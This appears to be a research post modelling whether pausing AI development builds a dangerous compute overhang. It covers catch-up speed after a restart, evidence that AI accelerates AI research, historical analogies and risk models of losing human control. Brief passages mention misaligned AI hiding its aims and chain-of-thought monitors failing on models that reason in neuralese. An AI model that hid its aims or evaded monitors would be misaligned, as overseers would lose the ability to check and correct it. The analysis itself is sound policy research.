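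The post uses several arbitrarily chosen inputs, and its numbers are meant only as an illustration. The software overhang in the model includes improvements that nobody has discovered yet, so it is larger than the stock of known but unused methods. Possible investment is fixed in the model, but one commenter pointed out that it doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips. A pause that let this spending continue could therefore increase the total overhang as well as change its composition.

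According to Forethought's analysis of algorithms, larger training runs make some inventions easier to spot, which adds a difficulty for plans that restrict software while compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, and researchers could hardly miss the gain. Plan A would let training runs grow a millionfold by 2035, so developers might keep finding powerful methods that regulators would then have to stop them from using.

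The fixed ceiling on training runs that Scher and colleagues describe would remain useful for longer if algorithms improve more slowly than they assume, even without a ban on research. If the compute needed for a given capability halves only every 13 months, it would take about seven years to fall a hundredfold, compared with a little over four at their assumed rate.

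## How quickly AI development would catch up after a restart

After a three-year pause that let chip sales continue but banned new algorithms, developers might be able to train as if they had 30 to 350 times as much compute as before. Better AI would not follow immediately, because they would first have to build whatever they still lacked and learn how to use what they already had. Construction takes years, but it would hardly delay a restart if builders had kept working during the pause. Developers would need months to learn, though AI systems might shorten that time.

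### Building more capacity

The more compute a company wants, the longer it has to wait. Epoch AI estimated typical waits in 2025:

| What the company has to do | Size of the investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
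| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new, advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait, but individual projects vary a lot. Elon Musk's xAI finished Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Meta's planned Hyperion site will take four or five years. Epoch AI thinks a government crash programme could shorten the waits, as could robots that speed up construction.

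These waits support Kokotajlo's argument that a ban on new chips would collapse more safely than Plan A. Developers who wanted a hundred times as much compute might need several years to build it, but they would need less time if they had prepared. A company can apply for permits before it has the money to build, so if investors expected the ban to fail, some sites might be ready for construction on the day it ended.

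If chip sales had continued during the pause, most of the data centres would already exist, and developers would have to wait only for additional ones. Investors' usual caution would also do little to slow the catch-up, because somebody would already have paid for the chips. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to see what one generation of AI earns before paying for a much larger one. In 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

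Some of those chips would be in the wrong place for training. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data and need very fast connections, so a company could not easily combine many small data centres built to serve customers. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster of 25,000 chips, according to Epoch AI, while a reader of AI Impacts's analysis guessed that about eight are enough to run it. A developer that used AI systems as researchers could therefore switch chips from serving customers to doing research without rewiring them.

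### Learning to train bigger models

A developer with enough chips for a training run a hundred times larger than its last one might still carry out the run badly. In an example from AI Impacts, a 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if the developer had completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, but nobody knows how much better.

To judge how quickly developers could catch up after a pause, AI Impacts suggests imagining that someone in 2018 had enough compute to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and asking how much weaker the model would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute matters most and developers could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, they would also need better methods that take years to develop. They could develop some of these during a pause that allowed research, but they could not test them at full scale.

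*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, assumes that developers need about three months to adapt algorithms to a larger scale. It uses this figure when comparing two models by how much more compute the older one's algorithms would have needed to match the newer one. The figure is part of a definition, not a measurement, but it gives a rough idea of what specialists consider reasonable. Training a leading model takes about another three months, according to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025). On these figures, the first model to use most of the stored compute would be ready about six months after the restart.

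Practice runs would not necessarily add much to the catch-up time. If a developer's chips need 100 days for the largest run it plans, they could complete a run a tenth as large in about 10 days and one a hundredth as large in a day. Before the pause, developers often had to wait for new hardware before each larger run. After the pause, they could do all three runs in under four months, plus the time their engineers needed to study the results and fix any problems.

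Developers could also use the extra chips to train models faster instead of training larger ones. With a hundred times as many chips, a three-month training run would take about a day if the work divided perfectly among them. In practice it would take longer, because the chips would spend more of their time exchanging data. Even so, today's training times do not rule out Forethought's estimate of a two-week intelligence explosion after three years of Plan A. But an explosion that fast would have to rely on models of roughly the old size, or on improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch, because the largest new models would still take months to train.

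### Lost staff, revenue and data

Companies could also lose some of the staff, revenue and user data that leading models bring in during a pause. Jeffrey Heninger, who studied overhang for AI Impacts in 2023, expects money to return faster than people. Investors can move their capital back soon after a ban ends. But if a ban looks likely to last more than a few years, students would choose other careers and some experienced researchers would leave, and companies would need longer to replace them.

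These losses would be largest under a broad ban like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which restricts research as well as training. They would be much smaller under a ceiling on training runs, because companies could keep their customers and most of their researchers. In McCluskey's scenario, the AI industry earns more at the end of a two-year pause than at the start. A narrow pause therefore leaves developers with more chips and more of the people and money needed to use them.

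### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems could replace some of the researchers who had left. Forethought wrote in 2025 that each leading company had only a few hundred people working on AI software, and that AI able to do their jobs could soon supply the equivalent of millions of such workers. It reports estimates that software progress would at first become 2 to 20 times faster, but calls them very speculative. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes possible obstacles to such a speed-up, including the need to retrain models from scratch, the cost of large experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but treats none as decisive.

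Catch-up time varies greatly across the range from 2 to 20. If developers advance *k* times as fast as the old trend, they gain *k* − 1 years on it each year, so they make up for a pause of *p* years in *p*/(*k* − 1) years. After a three-year pause, catching up takes three years at double the old speed, nine months at five times and about two months at 20 times.

AI development could catch up with its old trend and still be behind where it would have been without a pause, because AI systems would have sped up research during that time. AI systems that do research cause a catch-up surge only to the extent that the pause makes them more productive than they would otherwise have been at the same level of capability. Stored-up chips could have this effect by letting developers run more of these systems and give them more experiments to run.

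#### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI already speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

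METR relied partly on an index that combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to these tests less than other companies do.

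METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is very unsure of this figure but confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. This suggests that AI could speed up progress after a restart even if hardware grew at its usual rate.

If overall progress doubles, research has probably sped up by more than a factor of two. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance does not directly give Anthropic more chips or data. Suppose half of normal progress comes from additional compute and half from better algorithms. If compute contributes as much as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Research effort probably has to grow even more, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

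Faster coding alone would have a more limited effect. In a model by Thomas Kwa of METR, AI speeds up researchers' coding but not the rest of their work. If the rest is essential and took half their time before AI arrived, even instant coding would at most double their output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about some of his assumptions, but the same limit would apply after a restart if developers had plenty of AI programmers and still needed humans to decide what to test.

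*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be especially useful for predicting how quickly developers could use a large stock of new chips.

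#### The evidence from Google

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the company's own research, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal measure of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

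Both findings could be correct. The two companies use different models and different measures of progress, and Anthropic may have automated more of its research. METR's lower estimate for all developers combined fits this explanation. Google's position has also become less clear since October. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

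People still direct the work, even at Anthropic. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company has no system able to design and develop its own successor.

Experts disagree about how soon superintelligence or an intelligence explosion might come. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if AI's acceleration of AI research compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than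 50 percent.

If AI progress after a restart were only twice as fast as the old trend, a three-year pause would still leave AI behind that trend for years. Catching up within a few months would require either a much larger speed-up from AI systems doing research or a large boost from stored-up compute and algorithms. The evidence from Anthropic makes the larger speed-up more plausible than it was in 2023, when most of the debate about overhang took place.

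### Overhang in other technologies

Heninger looked for other technologies that had stopped improving because of something external, such as a war or a law, while an important input kept getting better. If overhang is common, such a technology should improve unusually fast after the interruption and return to its old trend.

He searched the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them showing how the cost and production of a technology changed over time. He also searched 21 case studies that AI Impacts had assembled to look for sudden technological jumps. In several hundred graphs, he looked first for a clear trend followed by a pause and a rapid recovery, and then for the causes. He also considered products that governments had banned and later legalized.

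Only the land speed record came close. The British driver John Cobb reached about 370 miles an hour in 1939, before the Second World War diverted industry to other work. He raised the record to 394 in 1947, but nobody made much more progress until 1963, when the American driver Craig Breedlove reached 407 in a car with a jet engine. By the end of 1965, Breedlove had reached 600. The record rose by less than 40 miles an hour in the 24 years to 1963, then by almost 200 in just over two years.

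Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during World War II, and at first the armed forces kept them for their own use. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Car builders then benefited from two decades of progress made for aircraft, much as AI developers might benefit after a pause from chips that companies had bought to serve customers.

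However, the record did not quite return to its old trend, and it stalled again after 1965. The case is also weak evidence about AI because few people worked on record-breaking cars, and even the most expensive ones cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have found a way to use a jet engine earlier.

Optical cables superficially fit the pattern better. Their performance stalled for a technical reason, then rose rapidly to its old trend and stayed on it for another decade. Engineers usually needed one major change to move to a new generation of cable, but this time they needed three that worked together. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as physicists invented new designs, so neither case shows what happens when a ban ends.

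Alcohol in the United States seemed a more promising case, because the government banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. But Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger concluded that catch-up growth is at least uncommon, and that AI would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. His example was nuclear power, which was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s before safety rules made new reactors much more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, but returning to the old trend would require cutting them by a factor of a million.

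A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggested that AI might differ from many other technologies because its progress may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. When progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, as it does in many fields, a pause leaves little unused potential.

This objection greatly reduces the number of relevant cases. A steady trend in the price of an industrial product is little evidence about overhang unless the trend was interrupted and an important input improved during the interruption. The land speed record met both conditions, and it partly caught up. One such case cannot show that AI would catch up, but the hundreds of other graphs are not strong evidence that it wouldn't. Heninger replies that AI companies buy a large share of the world's AI chips, whereas racing drivers bought almost no jet engines. A pause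 in AI would therefore slow progress in chips, while the pause in racing did not slow progress in engines. But the earlier estimates of chip sales suggest that a pause would probably not stop progress in chips if AI companies could keep serving customers.

Another reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships until it lapsed in 1936. The American navy grew enormously over the following decade. Heninger found that only the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, seemed to catch up. He then learned that the data on fleet sizes was sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The United States would also have built many ships during the Second World War with or without the treaty.

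### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The same difficulty arises with a halt in nuclear testing. In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons under informal commitments that any of them could abandon, but scientists could still design new weapons. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb on September 1, 1961, within two days of announcing that it would resume testing. It carried out almost 60 tests by the end of the year, compared with about 35 in all of 1958. One of them, on October 30, was the largest human-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

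The Soviet Union carried out almost 80 more tests in 1962, bringing its total since the start of the moratorium to close to 140. That is about as many as it would have carried out by testing continuously at its 1958 rate. The United States carried out roughly 105 tests over the same period, a third of what it would have carried out at its own 1958 rate. Both comparisons understate the recovery, because both countries rushed to finish tests in 1958 before the moratorium began.

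The speed of the Soviet restart shows that the country had prepared. Nobody can build a bomb and prepare a test site in two days, and President Kennedy said in a televised address in March 1962 that the preparations had gone on secretly for many months. The United States was less ready. It tested a bomb underground two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, partly because Kennedy was reluctant to resume those tests.

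Preparation explains only part of the burst. The Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin, when its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to show strength. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists about the decision in July 1961. They then designed and built the 50-megaton bomb in less than four months, although they drew on earlier work. The number of tests also measures a country's effort rather than how much its weapons improved.

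The nuclear testing moratorium is better evidence that a government can restart testing quickly than that it can recover all the progress it missed. Soviet scientists could prepare for new tests during the moratorium because it banned explosions but not design work. A cap on the size of training runs would similarly leave AI developers free to get their data, software and plans for larger models ready before it ended.

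## Whether added safety knowledge offsets faster progress

A collapsed pause would leave people with less time to respond to each new AI system, but researchers would know more about safety than they did when the pause began. The economist Li Gan built a model that compares both effects on one scale. It follows an AI company through the takeoff period, from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

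### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Gan uses Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the risk of having a system of a given capability in the world. It builds up every month, because the longer people use a system, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the risk of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each gain in capability, so a company stops adding to it when it stops advancing.

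At any moment, the hazard per month is

(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard per month at the current level of capability, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both kinds of hazard.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, *H* is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly lower than *H* because a catastrophe can happen only once.

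Gan sets *H* at 1.39 for development at full speed, which gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. That figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and many people would put it lower. Gan cites forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent.

The model also assumes that *H* is divided equally between state and step hazard, and that both rise steeply with capability. Because of this steep rise, and because progress is fastest at the end, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

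### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Suppose safety research is useless, and the company pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period. Its compute doubles every six months, so it restarts with four times as much as when it stopped. In the model, research speed varies as the square root of compute, so the company at first advances twice as fast as it would have without the pause. This advantage falls to about 1.35 times by the end of the period, because the company reaches each later level of capability with less extra compute.

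The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the company waits, because its existing system is still in use. It reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, because the company spends less time with each of the stronger and more dangerous systems. Overall, the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

In the model, the stored-up chips make development safer even though nobody has learned anything, which is the opposite of what critics of long pauses expect.

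A 12-month pause lowers the risk only if it starts before month 12.8. The later a company pauses, the more dangerous the system it has during the pause, while the reduction in risk after the restart hardly changes. A pause that starts in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. When Gan extends the takeoff period to 36 months, a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, and pausing helps only if it starts by month 30.

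The result also depends on weak systems being much safer than strong ones. If state hazard were the same at every capability level, the pause would raise the risk, because it would end the takeoff period about five months later. If all the danger came from step hazard, the pause would not change the risk.

A steady slowdown performs worse than an early pause when nobody learns anything. Gan tests a rule that cuts capabilities research from 50 to 7.7 percent of the company's compute, which stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. The company then spends longer with every system, including the most dangerous ones, and the risk rises by 5.4 points.

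All these results assume that step hazard is proportional to speed. A company that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard each month, but for half as many months, so the total stays the same. Much of the worry about overhang amounts to a claim that this assumption is wrong.

### If danger rises faster than speed

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the case without added safety knowledge. The hazard per month is proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power, here called *p*. If developers go through the same series of advances *m* times as fast, the hazard per month is *m*^*p* times as high but lasts 1/*m* as long, so the total hazard is multiplied by *m*^(*p*−1).

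When *p* is 1, speed doesn't change the total. This is the case in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where each new technology carries its own risk however many others arrive at the same time. When *p* is below 1, going faster reduces the total. Going ten times as fast makes the total ten times as large when *p* is 2, and a hundred times as large when *p* is 3.

For AI, *p* might be above 1. If new systems arrive faster than evaluators can test them, each gets less scrutiny. Developers may also build a new system with the help of an older one whose faults nobody has found yet. Belrose similarly argues that engineers need time to find and fix mistakes between one system and the next. But if a training method reliably produces a misaligned system that hides its aims, a few more months of testing might change little, and *p* would be closer to 1.

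Governments could also respond to faster progress by spending more on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, if governments do this optimally and have already begun to limit the danger, faster progress reduces the total risk as long as *p* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), even if *p* is above 1. Here *β* measures how sharply the hazard falls as people give up consumption for safety, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If *β* is 1.5 and *γ* is 2, the limit is 2.5.

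This reassurance would probably not apply to a collapsed pause, because governments that had just lost control of AI development would be unlikely to respond optimally. The result also relies on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases covers every risky biological experiment in a city, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. Checking AI systems may be more like buying protective equipment, because evaluators who are busy with one system cannot examine another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe their model as offering only limited lessons.

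In the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's blog post *Strategy* (2026), they write that faster growth increases the risk from new technologies if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Some growth is still safer than none, they argue, as long as existing technologies carry any risk.

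2PM treats this as an argument against pausing at all, because people remain exposed to existing dangers during a pause. That objection is strong against a permanent halt but much weaker against a pause of a few years that begins while AI systems are still fairly safe. In Gan's scenario, waiting a year at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, about 2 percent of the total.

A faster-than-proportional rise in step hazard would, however, reverse Gan's result for a pause without learning. If *p* were 2, the modest speed-up after the 12-month pause would add about 0.29 to the step hazard, more than the 0.173 that the pause saves. The probability of catastrophe would then rise from 75 to about 78 percent. This calculation extends the model and is not one of Gan's own results. But about one month's worth of safety research, at the rate Gan uses elsewhere, would be enough to cancel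 the increase.

### How much knowledge would offset a larger surge

Plan A would produce a much larger speed-up, so far more safety knowledge would be needed to offset it. If developers go through the same levels of capability *m* times as fast, and the pause has added *S* to safety knowledge, their step hazard is multiplied by

*m*^(*p*−1) × e^(−*S*)

The two effects cancel when *S* = (*p* − 1) × ln *m*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 25-fold speed-up (*m* = 25), the pause has to add 3.2 to *S* if *p* is 2 and 6.4 if *p* is 3.

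Gan's estimate of how fast *S* grows comes from another judgment by the AI Futures Project. The group thinks that a system in which outside assessors limit each company's risk could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this system as a 12-month pause and calculates that *S* must grow by 0.086 a month to produce the same improvement, which means that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan's companion paper on international agreements to pause, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), uses the same rate, at which a year of research removes 64 percent of later hazard.

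The table combines this rate with Forethought's figures for the speed of an intelligence explosion after Plan A collapses. Neither Gan nor Forethought makes this calculation, which assumes that capabilities stay frozen until the collapse. It gives the step hazard as a multiple of its value without a pause, so a figure above 1 means that the surge in progress raises the hazard more than the added safety knowledge lowers it. The last three columns repeat the calculation with Gan's assumption that speed is proportional to the square root of compute.

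| Collapse after | Speed (Forethought) | Step hazard if *p* = 2 | Step hazard if *p* = 3 | Speed (square root) | Step hazard if *p* = 2 | Step hazard if *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 times | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 times | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 25 times | 1.1 | 28 | 10 times | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 625 times | 0.02 | 13 | 100 times | 0.003 | 0.3 |

If *p* is 1, the added knowledge reduces step hazard in every case. If *p* is 2, it roughly cancels the effect of Forethought's surge after one or three years and easily outweighs it after ten. If *p* is 3, the surge outweighs the added knowledge in all three cases at Forethought's speeds, and in two of the three at the slower speeds.

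If *p* is 3, a collapse after three years is worse than one after ten, because Plan A's stock of chips grows much more slowly from 2034 while safety knowledge in this calculation keeps growing at the same rate. A collapse would therefore be most dangerous near the end of the rapid build-up.

Nobody has measured *p*, and there is no obvious way to measure it before a catastrophe. It might also depend on the pace of progress, since there might be enough time for testing at twice the normal pace but almost none at 25 times. The other inputs are also judgments, and changing them greatly changes the results.

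#### Fewer chips

If a pause left chip sales alone, the stock of chips would more plausibly grow only 4-fold to 16-fold over three years. Forethought's formula would then give a speed-up of 2.6 to 7 times. The step hazard would be 0.1 to 0.3 times its normal level if *p* is 2, and 0.3 to 2.2 times if *p* is 3. The case for a three-year pause is much stronger with this smaller stockpile.

#### Less time to learn during the takeoff

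The table is too favourable to the pause in one respect. Researchers also learn while AI is advancing, and a faster takeoff gives them less time to do so. In Gan's scenario, researchers add 1.55 to *S* over a normal 18-month takeoff, enough to cut the hazard by almost four fifths by the end. At 25 times the speed, the same takeoff would last about three weeks, and they would learn almost nothing.

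Allowing for this raises the step hazard at Forethought's speeds by a factor of about 2.5 after a one-year pause and 3.7 after a three-year pause. If *p* is 2, the results in the table rise from 1.1 for both pauses to about 2.8 and 4.2.

A drop in state hazard partly offsets this, because a company that advances quickly spends little time with each dangerous system. Half of the hazard in Gan's scenario is state hazard, and a fast takeoff would remove most of it. Step hazard could therefore almost double before the total exceeded the total without a pause. At Forethought's speeds, step hazard more than doubles, so the total still rises after a one-year or three-year pause. At the slower speeds, a one-year pause would leave the total about the same as no pause would, and a three-year pause would make it somewhat lower.

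#### More or less productive research

Companies could learn faster than Gan's basic rate by giving safety researchers the chips that capabilities research no longer uses. In the model, this raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 55 percent, but makes learning only 2.16 times as fast because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Three years at this rate would add 6.7 to *S*. That would slightly more than offset Forethought's 25-fold speed-up even if *p* were 3, not counting the learning lost during the takeoff.

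The ten-year results are the least reliable, because they depend on the assumption that safety research never gets harder. At a constant rate, ten years of work would cut the hazard to about one thirty-thousandth of its original level. In Bostrom's model, returns diminish sharply, and ten years of safety work would remove a little over 60 percent of the risk, about as much as Gan's researchers achieve in the first year. If Bostrom's reductions applied to step hazard and *p* were 2, a collapse after ten years of Plan A would make step hazard over 200 times as large as it would be without a pause. At the constant rate, it would be 0.02 times as large.

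This disagreement about later research matters as much as the disagreement about *p*. A long build-up of chips should worry anyone who expects the easy problems to run out within a year or two. But if *p* is not much above 2, someone who expects steady progress for a decade has a good reason to keep waiting.

#### The risk at the outset

The damage a pause could do depends on how dangerous AI would be without one, as Forethought pointed out, although the break-even formula does not. If the risk without a pause is 10 percent and half of it comes from step hazard, making step hazard 28 times as large, the worst result in the table, raises the risk to almost 80 percent. Under the same assumptions, a 75 percent risk rises to nearly 100 percent.

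### Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

The calculations so far assume that a safety method developed on today's AI protects just as well against much stronger AI. Belrose doubted this in 2023. Gan tests the assumption by letting safety knowledge lose value as AI becomes more capable. In the main test, half of what researchers know at the start of the takeoff period is still useful at the end.

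In the model, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed chips going to safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if all the resulting knowledge carries over. If only half carries over, the pause still cuts the probability to about 31 percent. These reductions depend on a controlled restart, in which the company returns to its old pace of development rather than surging ahead.

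Incomplete transfer of safety knowledge matters more after a collapse, because the knowledge that still works also has to offset the speed-up. With Forethought's speeds and *p* = 2, if only half of the added knowledge still works on the strongest systems, the step hazard at that level is 1.8 times as high as without a pause after one year, 5 times after three years and 3.6 times after ten. With full transfer, the ten-year figure was 0.02, the best result in the table.

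How much safety knowledge carries over probably depends on how developers make AI more capable. A larger version of a familiar model may have many of the same weaknesses, and the same tests could reveal them. A new design could make some methods useless. For example, monitors that read a model's written reasoning would fail on a model that reasons in neuralese instead of text. A collapse would free developers to use the designs that Plan A had forbidden, so safety knowledge could lose much of its value just as development sped up.

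#### Whether to pause early or late

If lessons fade as AI advances, there is a case for waiting until stronger systems are available to study. Gan compares starting dates for the same 12-month pause, again followed by a return to the old pace:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that carries over | Best time to start | Risk after the best pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 15 percent |
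| Tripled | All | At once | 15 percent |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2 | 31 percent |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9 | 27 percent |

A later pause is clearly better only when stronger AI makes research more productive and early lessons also fade. Even then, starting the pause in month 9 instead of immediately would lower the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

This gives limited support to Bostrom's advice to pause late. In the last row, the company makes about a fifth of its total progress in the first nine months and the rest in the next nine, so a pause that begins a few months too late would come after the most dangerous advances. With constant productivity and full transfer, a short pause at the usual rate of safety research does more harm than the research prevents from about month 16 onwards, because the existing system is already so dangerous.

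The comparison assumes that someone knows how far the takeoff has progressed. Real developers would have to guess, and in this scenario being early is much less harmful than being late.

### A restart that uses the spare chips for safety

Stored-up chips do not have to make development faster. After waiting a year, a company has four times as much compute, so the research it would have done without the pause takes only a quarter of the share of its chips. If capabilities research used to take half of the chips, it now takes an eighth. Every advance then arrives a year late but at the old pace, and the other seven eighths of the chips are free for safety research or customers.

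Gan calls this "learn-then-replay". In the most cautious version, the company uses all its compute for safety research for a year. It then repeats the normal takeoff over the next 18 months and devotes every spare chip to safety. At Gan's basic rate of learning, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 2 percent.

Under this plan, customers go without the company's AI for 30 months and lose about 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. In another version of the plan, they lose about 4 percent. The company studies safety for seven and a half months, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. That leaves a risk of about 8 percent.

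This plan also works less well if safety knowledge carries over poorly. Gan finds that for the cautious version to keep the hazard below 0.049 a month, safety research must be at least 69 percent as productive as Gan's basic rate if all the knowledge carries over, and at least 7 percent more productive than that rate if half of it is lost. The hazard limit is roughly in line with one the AI Futures Project has suggested.

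The plan works only if the company leaves most of its research capacity unused, and in a race it would have a strong reason to use it. Suppose two companies restart after the same year-long pause. One uses an eighth of its chips for capabilities research and takes 18 months to complete the takeoff. The other goes back to using half, and the model implies it finishes in about 11 months. The careful company would fall almost seven months behind, which is more than the usual gap between the leading American companies.

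Gan's model leaves out rivals and assumes that the company can tolerate arriving a year late. That might be reasonable for a leader that pauses while its competitors are a year behind. But after an international pause collapses, the competitors may be equally advanced and could all restart on the same day. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), instead models the pace of development as the outcome of a race among companies that would all suffer from the same catastrophe.

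Extra compute does not always make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make disaster more or less likely, depending on the size of the market. Beyond a critical market size, companies race to AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. In the model, mergers, binding commitments and limits on resources can each improve the outcome in some circumstances.

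A careful restart would need a binding commitment. In a staged restart, governments could require every company to limit capabilities research to a small share of its compute. Larsen and Dean's proposed limit of 15 percent is close to the 12.5 percent that Gan's company needs after a year. If the pause collapsed, however, there might be nobody left to enforce such a limit.

A larger stockpile makes this problem worse. If a company had a hundred times as many chips after three years of Plan A, it could repeat its old research with 0.5 percent of its compute and have almost all the rest available for safety. But a rival that put half its chips into capabilities research would advance ten times as fast, even on Gan's cautious assumption about how much extra compute speeds up research.

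## Whether unused compute makes a sudden collapse more likely

A large stock of unused compute makes the collapse of a pause more dangerous. It could also make a collapse more likely, because each chip added during the pause increases what somebody could gain by ending it. If so, the length of a pause is a poor guide to its stability. A ten-year pause with a fixed supply of chips might be less likely to collapse than a three-year pause in which the supply grows a hundredfold.

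### Which endings a stockpile makes more tempting

The table shows how a larger stockpile would probably affect each of the abrupt endings that AI Impacts lists.

| How the pause ends | Effect of a larger stockpile |
|---|---|
| The law or treaty expires | None on the date, but chip owners have more reason to oppose renewal |
| Events satisfy a condition for lifting it | Little, unless officials decide the question under pressure |
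| A court strikes it down | None on the legal question, but chip owners have more reason to sue |
| A government repeals it | Moderate, because chip owners would lobby harder |
| A government takes fright at a rival | Large, because the rival could advance very quickly |
| One party breaks out | Large, because it could succeed before others respond |

Commercial pressure for repeal may be weaker than the size of the stockpile suggests. Most of the chips would be earning money from customers during the pause, so their owners would be lobbying to increase profits rather than to put idle chips to use. The pressure would be stronger if companies had bought chips hoping for an early restart and could not find enough customers for them.

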